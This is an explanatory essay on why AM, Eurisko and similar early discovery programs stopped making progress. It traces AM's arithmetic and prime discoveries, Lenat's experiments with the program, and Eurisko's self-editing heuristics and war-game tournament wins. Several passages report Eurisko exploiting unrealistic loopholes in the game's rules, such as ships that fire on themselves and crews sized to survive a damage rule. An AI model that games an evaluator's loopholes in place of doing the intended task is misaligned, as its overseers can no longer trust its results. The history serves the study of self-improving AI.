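# Why early automated discovery systems plateaued and what that says about self-improving AI

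## What is an automated discovery system, and what counts as a plateau?

An automated discovery system is a computer program that proposes new concepts, conjectures, laws or designs, judges them, and builds on the ones it keeps. Researchers in artificial intelligence wrote the best-known early examples between the 1970s and the 1990s. AM, by Douglas Lenat at Stanford University, rediscovered much of elementary arithmetic starting from ideas about sets. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, also searched for better rules of discovery. BACON, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, recovered physical laws from tables of measurements. Each program made a series of discoveries and then stopped making progress.

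That history is relevant to self-improving AI, meaning an AI system whose work makes it or its successor better at such work. The early programs tried something similar on a small scale. They used their discoveries to make more, but eventually plateaued.

Discovery in this sense differs from solving a set problem. A theorem prover looks for a proof of a statement that a person has chosen. AM looked for concepts worth having and for statements about them that might be true, but it did not prove anything. Lenat wrote in *AM* (1976), his doctoral thesis on the program, that scientists usually find it easier to tackle a given problem than to propose a new one that is both interesting and manageable.

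### The discovery loop

The programs differ considerably in their internal design, but they share a loop. It starts with a representation, the language and data structures in which a program writes its concepts, rules or hypotheses. The representation determines what the program can express. AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 named fields, such as Definition, Examples, Generalizations and Worth, and stored procedures as short pieces of Lisp code. (Lenat called the fields "facets" in AM and "slots" in Eurisko.)

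The next part is a generator, which produces candidates. The early systems did this mostly with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that suggest, prune or rate steps in a search without guaranteeing success. For example, one of AM's roughly 250 heuristics proposed the task of generalizing any concept found to have very few examples, since a slightly looser concept might be more interesting. AM put such tasks on a ranked list, the agenda, with the reasons for each, and then carried out whichever task had the best reasons.

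An evaluator is whatever judges a candidate. It can be an interest score, a simulator, an experiment, a proof checker, a benchmark (a standard test with a score) or a person. AM relied on an interest score that its own heuristics computed. Eurisko designed fleets for a naval war game and had a simulator that could play out the battles. A program cannot learn from its evaluator anything the evaluator does not contain. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) gives the example of a program that does physics experiments inside a Newtonian simulator. However many experiments it runs, it can discover only Newtonian mechanics, perhaps in a new formulation, because the simulator does not include relativity.

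The same piece of code can act as both generator and evaluator. AM's heuristics, for example, suggested new directions and also limited the program's attention to the promising ones.

AM also used memory to build on its results. It discarded uninteresting notions, filed mildly interesting ones as entries in an existing record, and gave each very interesting one its own record. Each new record had dozens of blank fields, and filling any of them was a possible next task, so the search resumed from a larger base.

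Ken Haase, who built a successor to AM and Eurisko at MIT, thought this return path was central. His argument in *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) rests partly on counting. A program with *n* starting concepts and a rule that combines any two of them, in order, into a new definition can form *n*² definitions. AM started with 115 concepts, so such a rule would give 13,225 definitions, after which the program would have nothing left to combine. If the new definitions go back in as inputs, the second round has 13,340 concepts and about 178 million ordered pairs. This growth allows a program to get past the trivial consequences of its starting point, but it also means the program needs heuristics, since no machine can examine everything for more than a few rounds.

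Haase used the term "closure" for the requirement that a program's new concepts be usable as inputs to the process that made them. When concepts at some level of sophistication can't be reused this way, progress stops there, however much computing time remains.

### One turn of the loop: from divisors to primes

*Results* (1976), a chapter of Lenat's thesis, traces one good run of AM task by task. At one point in the run, AM had just built an operation that takes a whole number and returns the set of its divisors, the numbers that divide it without remainder. For 12, these are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12. AM found many examples, though slowly, and the user supplied a faster procedure.

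The generator's move at this point was to look at extremes. Lenat later stated the heuristic as follows: if *f* is an interesting function, and *b* is an interesting, extreme subset of its possible outputs, then define and study *f*⁻¹(*b*), the set of inputs that *f* sends into *b*. Here *f* is "divisors of" and *b* is the collection of sets with exactly two members. The new concept is therefore

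{ *n* : *n* has exactly two divisors }.

AM defined four such sets together, for numbers with zero, one, two and three divisors, and labelled them 0-Div, 1-Div, 2-Div and 3-Div.

The system evaluated each concept by looking for examples. It found no numbers with zero divisors and only the number 1 with one divisor, so it lowered both concepts' Worth, a rating from 0 to 1000. It found plenty of numbers with two divisors, which mathematicians call primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), and raised that concept's Worth.

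AM kept the concept in memory and began to use it. Every number it found with three divisors (4, 9, 25 and so on) was a perfect square. AM took the square roots, found that they all belonged to 2-Div, and conjectured that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three. Some tasks later, it found only one way to write each number it tried as a product of primes. That is the unique factorization theorem, a basic result of number theory, although AM had only examples and no proof.

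Haase used the same episode to illustrate closure. If AM had recorded the pattern as a statistical remark about divisors, there would have been no concept of primes to use in later conjectures. The two accounts agree on the loop's inputs and outputs, but Haase credits the discovery to a different heuristic, one that forms the overlap of two concepts when some but not all examples of one are also examples of the other.

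### Three kinds of stall

A plateau is the point after which a discovery system, left running, produces few or no further valuable results. People also say a program "stalled" or "failed" in situations that do not fit this definition, and they often confuse three events.

The program may halt because it crashes or fills the machine's memory. AM's typical run ended this way after about 200 tasks and an hour of processor time, on a computer with 256 thousand words of main memory.

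A discovery system may also plateau while it keeps running, as its hit rate falls. The hit rate is the share of new candidates worth keeping, and it depends heavily on what "worth keeping" means. Lenat estimated that AM ended up with 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers. The hit rate is about 14% if only the winners count and 68% if the acceptable concepts count too. Both figures are averages over a whole run, so they can't reveal a plateau, which requires tracking the rate from beginning to end.

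Published results can also stop because the builders stop working on the program, whether or not it could have discovered more. *When Will Machines Learn?*, a later essay by Lenat, dates his work on AM and Eurisko to 1975–1984. He then turned to Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, which had taken a person-century of effort by the time of *CYC* (Lenat, 1995).

These events can coincide. The *Results* chapter attributes the end of AM's runs to lack of space but adds that performance began to degrade near the end anyway. More memory would have fixed the first problem but perhaps helped little with the second.

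A falling hit rate is weak evidence of a plateau. Lenat observed in *EURISKO*, his main paper on that program, that research fields often bog down for a while before a burst of new finds, so anyone who drops a topic at the first sign of levelling off will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. An empty agenda is stronger evidence, because it means the program's own rules can generate no more tasks. Eurisko came close to this in its work on the war game, when its list of tasks shrank over days until the program merged it back into a general list about games.

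Being slow is different from having plateaued. In one experiment, Lenat made AM choose at random among the top 20 or so tasks on its agenda instead of taking the best. AM still made major discoveries, but they took about three times as much processor time. A faster computer can make up for that kind of slowness, but it cannot do much for a program that has run out of worthwhile things to try.

What we can learn from the early programs depends on why their progress stopped. If AM stopped only because it filled a 1970s computer's memory, better hardware removed that obstacle long ago, and we can learn very little about today's AI from the episode. If AM's hit rate collapsed, the cause might be its method, its evaluator or its domain (a small domain may just have few good things to find), and some of those causes could affect a modern system too. If progress stopped mainly because Lenat moved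 on, the lack of later results mostly reflects his career, though his reasons for leaving may still be evidence about the programs.

For decades, outsiders could not run the original programs to check. Their source files sat in a public archive behind a password until Lenat's death, according to *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, a web page about the recovered files. At least Eurisko can now be run. seveno4's *EURISKO*, a public code repository, has a version that works on a revived form of the original programming environment.

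### Better results and better methods

A discovery system can find more results with the same search method, or it can change the method. Lenat's 1983 model of theory formation separates the two fairly cleanly. The learner repeats the first four steps in a loop: gather data about new concepts, notice regularities, form and test hypotheses, and make new definitions that shorten the most useful hypotheses. In the fifth step, which should happen only occasionally, it writes new heuristics from hindsight. In the sixth, which should be rarer still, it extends or changes its representation.

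AM used only the first four steps. When it added primes to its records, it had a better result, but its 250 heuristics stayed as Lenat had written them. If AM had written the rule "study the inputs that lead to extreme outputs" itself, it would have had a better method, which it could then have applied to functions unrelated to divisors.

AM is one borderline case, because it adjusted the Worth ratings that helped decide what it tried next. Lenat once reset all 115 initial ratings to 200 before a run, and AM made roughly the same major discoveries in the same order, but took about three times as long to make each one. The delay shrank as the run went on, and by the end many ratings had returned close to their usual values. So AM was learning what to try next, using rules that did not change.

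Eurisko went further by storing heuristics as records like any other concept, so that heuristics could create and edit other heuristics. It could also define new kinds of slot. Lenat put the program's control procedure, the code that selects topics and tasks, into the same editable form, hoping Eurisko would improve it. Its attempts always led to bugs, so being able to modify a method is evidently not enough to improve it.

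The distinction between finding results and finding better methods matters for self-improving AI because improvements in method can compound. A better heuristic makes later searches more productive, including the search for more heuristics. But the search for better methods is itself a discovery loop. It needs a generator and an evaluator, it has a hit rate, and it can plateau even while the system keeps finding ordinary results.

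### Language models and agents in the loop

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers set the weights by training it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. It can write prose, proofs or computer code by predicting one piece after another. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that carries out the commands the model writes. The program adds the outcome of each command to the text the model reads before it writes the next one.

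A language model or an agent can serve as the generator in the loop. A researcher gives the model the best candidates so far and asks for a better one, an evaluator runs or checks the answer, and the memory keeps high-scoring candidates for the next request. With an agent, the model can also run tests and revise a candidate before submitting it. The rules of thumb in such a system are mostly stored in the model's weights, so nobody can read them as a list.

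The difference between results and method also applies to self-improving AI. A model with fixed weights that finds ever faster versions of a program is improving its results but not its method. The method improves if developers train the model on its own successes, or if the model discovers a better way to train the next one.

### The candidate explanations

Five explanations for the early plateaus recur in the literature.

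- Representation: the programs' languages suited the ideas they began with, and further on small changes to a concept or rule rarely produced anything meaningful.
- Heuristics: the starting rules of thumb fitted the starting concepts, and the programs failed to find good new rules for the territory they reached.
- Evaluator: the programs could not tell valuable results from dull or spurious ones well enough to steer by.
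- Knowledge and computing power: the programs knew too little about the world, or ran on machines too small for the search.
- The programmer's hidden contribution: a person chose the starting concepts, supplied procedures and interpreted the output, so the program itself had discovered less than it seemed to.

Lenat favoured more than one of these explanations over the years. He blamed heuristics in his thesis, gave representation a crucial role in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, written with Brown, and by 1987 was pointing to missing common-sense knowledge. That October, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich discussed all three explanations in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an AI mailing list. Dietterich wrote that none of them had been rigorously tested by experiment or analysis, and that more than ten years after AM, nobody understood why it had worked in the first place.

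## What did AM discover, and where did it stop?

Lenat's thesis describes AM's starting concepts, gives its heuristics in English and numbers the tasks of one good run from 1 to 256. Lenat also altered the program in several ways and reported what changed. This record is detailed enough to follow AM to the point where it slowed down, and to check parts of Lenat's explanation that it slowed down because it could not write new heuristics.

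AM's 115 starting concepts came from elementary set theory. They included collections such as sets, lists and bags (a bag is unordered, like a set, but can hold the same item more than once), operations such as union and insertion, and general notions such as equality. Lenat gave AM nothing about numbers or proof, and left most facets of each concept's record blank.

### How AM chose its next task

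Nearly every task was to fill in or check one facet of one concept. With a couple of hundred concepts and up to 20 blank facets each, there were about 4,000 possible tasks. Each took 10 or 20 seconds of processor time, so AM could get through only a small fraction of them. Lenat guessed that at a typical moment about six of the thousands of possible tasks would look reasonable to a human.

AM relied on its heuristics to find those few. Each heuristic was an if-then rule that could add a task to the agenda, create a concept, or change an entry in a facet when its conditions held. One rule dealt with predicates, which are tests that come out true or false. It applied when AM had spent at least 10 seconds trying a predicate on random items and had found some successes, but fewer than one for every 20 failures. The rule then proposed generalizing the predicate, with its low success rate recorded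 as the reason. For example, after AM compared 244 random pairs of lists and found only two equal pairs, the rule added "fill in generalizations of List-equality" to the agenda.

The rule also rated its own reason, by multiplying the ratio of failures to successes by three. Here that gives 3 × 242/2 = 363, on a scale up to 1000. The reasons themselves were fixed English sentences that AM could not interpret, but it combined their ratings *R*₁, *R*₂ and so on into a priority for the task:

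priority = (√(*R*₁² + *R*₂² + …) / 1000) × (0.2*A* + 0.3*F* + 0.5*C*)

*A* and *F* are fixed values that Lenat assigned to the type of action and the facet, and *C* is the concept's current Worth. AM capped the first factor at 1. Suppose the task is to check the examples of primes, with *A* = 100, *F* = 700 and *C* = 800. If its four reasons are rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, the square root is about 648, so the priority is 0.648 × 630, or about 408. The priority also set the task's time budget, so this task could use up to about 41 seconds.

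Lenat had expected to revise this formula, but it worked well enough to keep. He thought the details mattered little as long as more reasons and a more valuable concept both raised a task's priority. Tasks similar to the one AM had just finished got an extra reason, "focus of attention", which made AM less likely to hop between topics.

Lenat attached each of AM's heuristic rules to the most general concept it applied to. Once AM had picked a task, it looked for rules by searching upward from the concept at hand through its generalizations. The rules were mostly near the top of this hierarchy. According to *Results*, 121 of the 250 belonged to the concept "Any-concept", while a typical specialized operation had a handful or none. AM could therefore apply all the general rules to a new concept immediately, but it had few or no rules specific to that concept.

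### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

The numbered run in *Results* begins with about 40 tasks on sets, bags and lists. At task 41, AM searched for examples of equality and found very few, so it loosened the definition in several ways. One looser version, Same-size, accepted any two collections of the same length.

AM then built a standard representative for each size, a bag containing only copies of the symbol T. The user renamed these bags "Numbers", so that (T T T) is 3. (Critics later disputed how much of this step was the program's own work.)

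Arithmetic followed within a few tasks, because AM already had operations on bags and only had to restrict them to bags of T's. Merging (T T) with (T T T) gives five T's, so bag union became addition. Bag difference became subtraction, and bag intersection became "the smaller of two numbers". Multiplication came at task 57, from an operation that replaces each item in one bag with a copy of a second bag and merges the copies. AM also reached multiplication by other routes, including repeated addition, and raised multiplication's Worth because several routes led to it.

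AM produced many of its next concepts by reusing a few standard techniques. It gave an operation the same input twice, which turned addition into doubling and multiplication into squaring. It also inverted operations, which produced halving and square roots. The inverse of multiplication lists every way to write a number as a product. For 12, these are (12), (2 6), (3 4) and (2 2 3).

*Designing a Rule System That Searches for Scientific Discoveries* (Lenat and Harris, 1977) describes AM getting from multiplication to primes in two steps, first inverting multiplication to get divisors and then looking at the extremes. The numbered run was less direct. AM inverted multiplication at task 90 but did not define divisors until task 144, after exploring combinations of operations at length and after the user had supplied a faster factoring procedure.

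After defining primes, AM went back to the lists of factorizations, picked out those made up only of primes, and conjectured unique factorization at task 181.

AM had also recorded an analogy between multiplication and addition because both could take a whole bag of numbers as input. It therefore examined sums in the same way. Lenat published a more detailed account of this episode from another session. AM found that, apart from 0 and 2, the even numbers it checked were sums of two primes, and it conjectured that this holds for every even number above 2. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742.

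AM then printed that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". This apparent mathematical taste came from a single rule. When AM created a concept from the extreme cases of an operation, the rule marked conjectures linking the concept to that operation as probably useful. Primes came from divisors, so unique factorization qualified, while a conjecture about adding primes did not. In the same printout, AM warned that no task on its agenda had a value above 200. Lenat counted 700 or more as "excitement", so by its own ratings AM had very little left worth doing when it reached its most famous conjecture.

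The numbered run leaves out AM's best discoveries, which came in other sessions. The most notable was the idea of numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat "knew" that primes were far more valuable and was unhappy to see AM spend so long on numbers with many divisors. But AM found a regularity in how these numbers factor, and Lenat worked out a small theory of them by hand. He later learned that the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity, though their results only partly overlapped. Lenat said the project had produced a "minuscule" amount of new mathematics.

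AM's discoveries also had large gaps. It defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication, found no obvious properties, and dropped it. It isolated the numbers that have no whole-number square root but never came close to discovering fractions. Lenat wrote that AM never mastered remainders, "greater than", greatest common divisors or exponentiation, and that this halted its progress in number theory.

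### The end of a run

A typical run ended after about 200 tasks, when AM ran out of memory with its performance already degrading. By then it had about 300 concepts, and roughly a third of the new ones were useless.

AM's ratings partly separated good concepts from bad ones. The bad ones had much lower Worth ratings, and AM spent an average of only 1.5 tasks on each, about half as many as on each good one. But Lenat counted only two moments of great insight, and about twenty times as many of "stupid misdirection". In one kind of misdirection, AM repeatedly combined Compose, the operation that chains two operations together, with itself, which produced an unwieldy operation with almost no use. Lenat added a rule to stop most such loops.

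The task list gives a rough picture of the decline. AM reached Goldbach's conjecture at task 198 of 256. It spent 21 of the remaining 58 tasks on what Lenat labelled "losing compositions". The others produced a few real results, such as *x* + *x* = 2*x* and an odd derivation of prime pairs (primes that differ by two, such as 17 and 19). AM had also spent 16 tasks in the middle of the run on a batch of mostly unproductive operations, so these counts don't cleanly measure a falling success rate.

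A longer run gives better evidence. During an experiment with the Worth numbers, AM completed about a thousand tasks in a couple of hours of processor time. The experiment had slowed its major discoveries by a factor of about three, so the run was equivalent to somewhat more than 300 ordinary tasks, well past the usual end. Yet AM mostly made and missed the same major discoveries as usual. I would not put much weight on one run, but it suggests that somewhat more memory would not have taken AM much further.

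### Experiments on the program

Most of Lenat's experiments changed how AM chose among tasks. The slowdowns below are approximate, and he thought AM was too ad hoc for numerical results to mean much.

| Change to AM | Effect on the rate of major discoveries |
|---|---|
| All 115 starting Worths set to 200, then free to change | About 3 times slower, with the delay shrinking over the run |
| Those 115 Worths held at 200 throughout | The delay still shrank |
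| All Worths held at 200, including those of new concepts | The delay grew, to a factor of about 5 |
| Random choice among the top 20 or so tasks | About 3 times slower |
| Best task and a random task in alternation | Up to 2 times slower |
| Random choice from the whole agenda, with no task ever dropped and all Worths starting at 200 | At least 100 times slower |
| A person steering AM toward known results | 2 to 3 times faster |

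The starting Worths originally ranged from 100 to 600. Holding them at 200 did little lasting harm, because AM soon moved on to concepts such as primes and square roots, which had their own Worths. When Lenat froze those Worths too, AM had no lasting record of what had proved interesting. It worked in short bursts and then jumped to unrelated concepts.

The exact order of the best 20 tasks made a difference of about a factor of three, and a knowledgeable person could gain only about another factor of three. Choosing at random from the whole agenda, which grew to about 500 tasks, did far more damage. It's hard to say how much of that damage came from the random choice, because Lenat also reset the Worths and kept tasks that AM would normally have discarded.

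He also tried ranking tasks by the number of reasons for doing them, ignoring the ratings. Tasks with several poor reasons rose to the top. AM never chose some types of useful tasks, such as checking the examples of a concept, because they usually had only one or two reasons.

#### Would 20 processors have helped?

In his 1976 thesis, Lenat predicted from the random-choice experiment that 20 processors working in parallel, each running one of the top 20 tasks, would speed up major discoveries by less than a factor of 20. A 1978 text of *Results* adds "more like a factor of 3". Lenat never tested the prediction, and the factor of 3 doesn't follow directly from his figures.

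Choosing randomly among the top 20 tasks tripled the processor time per discovery. Twenty processors working this way should therefore make discoveries 20/3, or nearly seven, times as fast as one processor working normally.

A factor of three makes more sense if the processors work in rounds, with every processor waiting for the longest task to finish before starting the next round. AM gave low-priority tasks less time, and in the random experiment the average allotment fell from 30 seconds to 15. If actual running times also halved, then tripling the processor time per discovery means each discovery took six times as many tasks. Twenty tasks run side by side would then do the work of 20/6, or about 3.3, ordinary tasks, for an overall speedup of about 3.3.

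Lenat's data are therefore consistent with a gain of anywhere from about three to seven. The real gain could have been smaller, because both estimates depend on the tasks contributing independently. AM's best work came in chains where one task led to the next, and running other tasks at the same time does not shorten a chain.

Lenat thought that if unlimited processors ran every task on the agenda at once, discoveries would come at an ever faster pace, because the agenda would grow exponentially. This is difficult to reconcile with his view that AM's heuristics were what held it back. The extra processors would carry out far more tasks, but the same heuristics would still propose them.

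#### Different starting concepts

Lenat also removed the concept of equality, from which AM normally derived numbers. AM never rediscovered equality or reached numbers by another route. It spent its time on different kinds of collection and produced "large quantities of boring results". When he added the Cartesian product, which forms all pairs of items from two sets, AM found multiplication by that route first and explored it more persistently. *Results* concludes that AM may have been more specialized than Lenat expected, able to advance along only one or two main lines.

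The move to plane geometry was more encouraging. Lenat added simple concepts such as point, line, angle and triangle, along with equality for each. He supplied definitions and specified the types of input and output for the new operations, but added no heuristics. The work took about 20 hours. AM found examples of all the new concepts and derived congruent and similar triangles. It also kept rederiving a relation that Lenat called "timberline", in which two triangles share an angle and the sides opposite it are parallel.

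AM even found a use for Goldbach's conjecture in approximating any angle from 0 to 180 degrees, to within one degree, as the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees. (Lenat counted 0 and 1 as primes.) Lenat admitted that this was esoteric. He also thought AM had no hope of proposing plausible geometric conjectures without some way to picture a diagram. Still, the general heuristics had worked on concepts he had not written them for.

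### Lenat's diagnosis in 1976

Lenat measured AM's progress in levels. A program reaches a new level when it defines a valuable group of connected concepts in terms of lower-level ones. AM made only three major advances, each of one level. It went from sets to numbers and arithmetic, then from there to primes and divisibility, and it climbed one level in geometry.

Lenat concluded that AM's main limitation was its inability to make powerful new heuristics for its new concepts. This could slow AM down because of how it stored its rules. Lenat had supplied rules suited to the starting concepts, but AM would have had to write any special rules for numbers or primes itself. As it moved further from its starting point, it had to rely on increasingly general rules, such as applying rules about objects of any kind to numbers. Those rules could still propose tasks, but they had less and less to do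 with what made the concept worth studying.

Writing better rules was hard for two reasons. First, Lenat had allowed the conditions of a rule to be almost any piece of Lisp code, which made the rules difficult for AM to inspect or construct. He had not foreseen that it would need to. He later attributed more of both AM's success and its limits to Lisp. Second, and more generally, heuristics are what Lenat called "compiled hindsight": people usually learn which approach works in a field after they have worked in it, but a program entering a new field needs that advice before it has the experience. The closest AM came to writing a rule was the note it attached to primes about which conjectures would be useful, and even that came from a template Lenat had supplied.

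Lenat also blamed AM's lack of real-world experience, which mathematicians draw on for analogies. The original design had an "Intuitions" facet that let AM run small simulated physical experiments. He removed it because AM could find only the relationships he had foreseen when he wrote the simulations.

The geometry experiment fits the diagnosis fairly well. The same general rules became productive again for one level when AM was given a new set of simple concepts, which suggests that distance from the starting concepts mattered more than the length of the run. The equality experiment is harder to interpret. If all of arithmetic depended on one starting concept, AM might have stopped because its other concepts could not produce anything interesting, whatever heuristics it had.

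A direct test would have been to write good heuristics for numbers by hand and see whether AM reached a third level. Lenat doesn't report trying this, and he saw that a rule added to produce a missing discovery might already contain that discovery. He also didn't systematically remove heuristics to see which ones mattered. Each trial would have taken an hour or two of processor time, and many rules were so interwoven in the code that he could not easily track what each contributed.

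Lenat was still optimistic that AM could be repaired. It had very few meta-rules, meaning rules that work on other rules, and his intuition was that the "right" ten could correct this deficiency.

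## What did Eurisko add, and where did it stop?

Lenat was already working on Eurisko in 1976, when Stanford accepted his thesis on AM. He thought AM had slowed down because it could not write new heuristics, and the obvious remedy was to have the program study heuristics the way it studied sets or numbers. This was much harder than he expected. After about six years, Eurisko had designed the winning fleet in two national war-game tournaments and found some new electronic devices. Much less is known about how its progress ended.

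### What changed from AM

AM stored its heuristics inside the records of its mathematical concepts. In Eurisko, each heuristic had its own record, which listed its Worth, creator and history of use. AllenRobert (1984), in *EURISKO/AM review*, a message to an online discussion group, identified this as a central difference between the programs. A heuristic could therefore take another heuristic as its input, just as it could take a set or a spaceship.

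Lenat made no distinction between ordinary rules and rules about rules. Eurisko eventually separated the two itself, mainly for aesthetic reasons, and kept the distinction after detecting that rules about rules took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat thought the extra time made sense in hindsight, because testing one new rule might require first creating and testing a dozen ordinary concepts.

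Lenat's first attempts to apply heuristics to each other gave terrible results. Each heuristic was a rule with two working parts, an IF and a THEN, and each part was a large block of Lisp code, sometimes more than a page long. Changing a block nearly always made the rule useless, so Lenat started breaking the rules into smaller pieces. He looked for code that many rules shared and gave it a separate slot. For example, many rules ended by printing a message, so he moved the printing commands into a new slot called ThenFinallyPrint.

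By the early 1980s, none of Eurisko's rules had a plain IF or THEN slot, and the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. Changing pieces this small often produced working rules. Each kind of slot had its own record describing what could go in it. Eurisko could create new kinds, and it defined about one for every seven heuristics it found.

Lenat also replaced AM's single agenda with one for each topic. There were initially eight topics, including games, number theory and device physics. Eurisko chose a topic and worked on it for anything from minutes to, rarely, days. It repeatedly chose a task from that topic's agenda, then chose which rules to run for that task. A task could be on several agendas, so one about palindromic numbers might appear under both number theory and aesthetics. If a task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that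 might help it succeed next time.

The agendas could change too. One rule proposed splitting any agenda that had more than four times the average number of tasks, and other rules merged agendas that had become too short into the agendas of more general topics.

### One cycle of the fleet game

Eurisko's best-known work was on Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules fill more than a hundred pages. A player sets about 50 parameters for each ship, such as its armour, engines, fuel and weapons. Each parameter has about ten possible values, so there are around 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. The battles involve little tactical skill, so the better-designed fleet usually wins.

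Lenat had never played the game. He typed in 146 concepts, from Weapon to Meson Gun, each about half a page long. He added three heuristics for simulated battles, which checked whether a battle was over, predicted the winner and detected stalemates. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with one enormous gun. The game's designers had built a mathematical model that produced a similar design.

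Eurisko started each cycle by changing an existing fleet, such as by adding ships, making them smaller or giving them different weapons. These changes were random at first. It discarded any fleet that broke the game's rules and then simulated a battle between two fleets, which took 2 to 30 minutes.

Eurisko then compared the winning fleet with the losing one. If the winner had heavier armour and more ships, either difference could explain the result, so Eurisko would write a design rule favouring each. It would check both rules against its records of earlier battles. If both fit the records, it would design new fleets that followed one rule and broke the other, and see which won. The rules it kept then restricted the changes it could make to the next fleet, so its designs became less random over time.

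Sometimes the results were circular, with fleet A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. Eurisko then kept all the fleets involved, lowered their Worths, and tried a very different design.

The comparison could also point to the wrong cause. The Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 because a ship could carry enough armour to be immune to them. But the rule Eurisko derived from their failure was to avoid buying many weapons that can't hit anything at one of the game's two ranges. Lenat thought this was good advice, even though range was not the guns' main problem.

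Some of Eurisko's strangest ideas came from accidents. In one simulated battle, the only survivor of a losing fleet was a tiny "lifeboat", so agile that the enemy missed it round after round. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, then searched for something that could destroy it. The search produced a slow, unarmoured ship with the largest possible computer and a single accelerator weapon, which was almost useless against armoured ships but very easy to aim.

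Lenat reported using 1,300 hours of processor time on this work. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), an article based partly on an interview with Lenat, reports about 10,000 simulated battles, which works out at just under eight minutes each. Lenat went through the results each morning, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked.

### The 1981 and 1982 tournaments

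In July 1981, Lenat entered Eurisko's fleet in the national tournament in San Mateo, California. It had 96 ships, while most opponents had about 20 much more expensive ones. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a post by collins355 on a players' forum, reproduces the fleet list. Seventy-five of the ships were identical hollowed-out asteroids, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile batteries. The rest were fuel tenders and specialists, including seven lifeboats and three lifeboat killers.

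Eurisko had summed up much of this design in one general rule, which was to almost always choose a solution just short of the extreme. The fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100. The main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and one of each type of small weapon rather than none or many.

Lenat's figures for the most common kind of battle show why the design worked:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
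|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

Most of the opponent's large ships destroyed one of Eurisko's ships in the first exchange. Eurisko lost three ships for every one it destroyed, but it had enough ships to withstand those losses, and the opponent had fewer guns left for each new exchange. The battle ended with the fifth exchange.

The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing a shot. The opponent in the final had a fleet like Eurisko's, with heavily armoured ships, low agility and few large guns, but he had no lifeboat and no way to destroy one. He gave up after Lenat pointed out that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, Lenat could leave its unhittable lifeboat at the front, withdraw and repair all the other ships, and effectively start the battle again.

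So a human player had arrived at a similar, if less extreme, fleet. *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications* (Housman, 1982), a draft of proposed rule changes, does not mention Eurisko, but describes armoured "rocks" as the surprise winners of the year's tournaments and the nuclear missile as the best weapon. This suggests that good players could have come up with Eurisko's basic design themselves. The lifeboat and its counter look more distinctive, since Lenat saw nothing like them in the other fleets.

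Lenat did not think Eurisko had learned much about naval warfare. He wrote that its findings "were not fundamental rules for fleet and ship design" but anomalies and unrealistic loopholes in the game. For example, damage to a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough.

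This may slightly understate Eurisko's contribution. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among players, Pete considers the lifeboat an obvious exploit but attributes the core of the fleet to Lanchester's law. In this early twentieth-century model of combat, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers when everyone can fire at everyone else. If Pete is right, Eurisko also rediscovered an old military principle, though it is hard to say how much that principle and the game's peculiar damage rules each contributed.

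The organisers changed the rules for 1982, banning repairs among other things. Eurisko produced a very different fleet, mostly of fast ships with no armour, and won again. It had also found a new loophole, in which a damaged ship would fire on itself and sink so that it did not reduce the fleet's agility.

The second win is better evidence than the first that Eurisko had improved its method rather than just found one good fleet. Many of its specific design rules were now useless, but most of the general ones still applied. It used the "nearly extreme" rule to quickly design a ship with powerful weapons and practically no defence, and this ship led the opponent in the final to resign. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers had announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, which would not have been enough time for the program to find a winning fleet in the first year.

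Lenat had some earlier warning, however. A copy of Housman's draft in his computer files dates from February 4, 1982, five months before the tournament, and it already proposed ending repairs and letting a lucky dice roll hit any fighter. Lenat also did not report a comparison run without the rules Eurisko had learned in 1981, and Pete searched for a listing of the 1982 fleet but did not find one. The learned rules probably helped, but it is unclear how much.

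### Chips, mathematics and other fields

For his next large project, Lenat worked with James Gibbons, an engineering professor at Stanford, to design three-dimensional microchips, which stack circuits in layers. At first Eurisko combined regions of different materials and simulated how electric charge moved through them. It quickly found several standard components, including a common type of transistor, because each had a short description in the language Lenat had given it. Gibbons thought this was too low a level to work at, so they switched to designing patterns of conducting paths, which he could then try to build.

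In its chip work, Eurisko generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, looked for functions it recognised, and rated the result. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, which Lenat considered a suitable rate for such a program. At one in five, nobody would have needed AI to find them, and at one in a billion, the computers of the 1980s could not have found them. The chip work took about ten times as much computing time as the fleets.

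Heuristics about symmetry almost immediately produced the most useful find, a small device that computed two logical functions at once and became the basic building block for later designs. Lenat traced another find, a very compact memory cell, to a bug. Eurisko had removed some conditions from a test, including those that checked for the edges of the design grid, so regions on the right edge counted as neighbours of regions on the left edge. The cell can work in reality, but only on a Möbius strip, a band with a half-twist.

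The same heuristics were useful in very different fields. AM had turned addition into doubling by giving an operation the same input twice. The general form of this heuristic is to see what happens when two parts of something coincide. In the fleet game, it led to fighters that could carry themselves into battle without a carrier ship, and in chip design, to a single piece of metal controlling the gates both above and below it.

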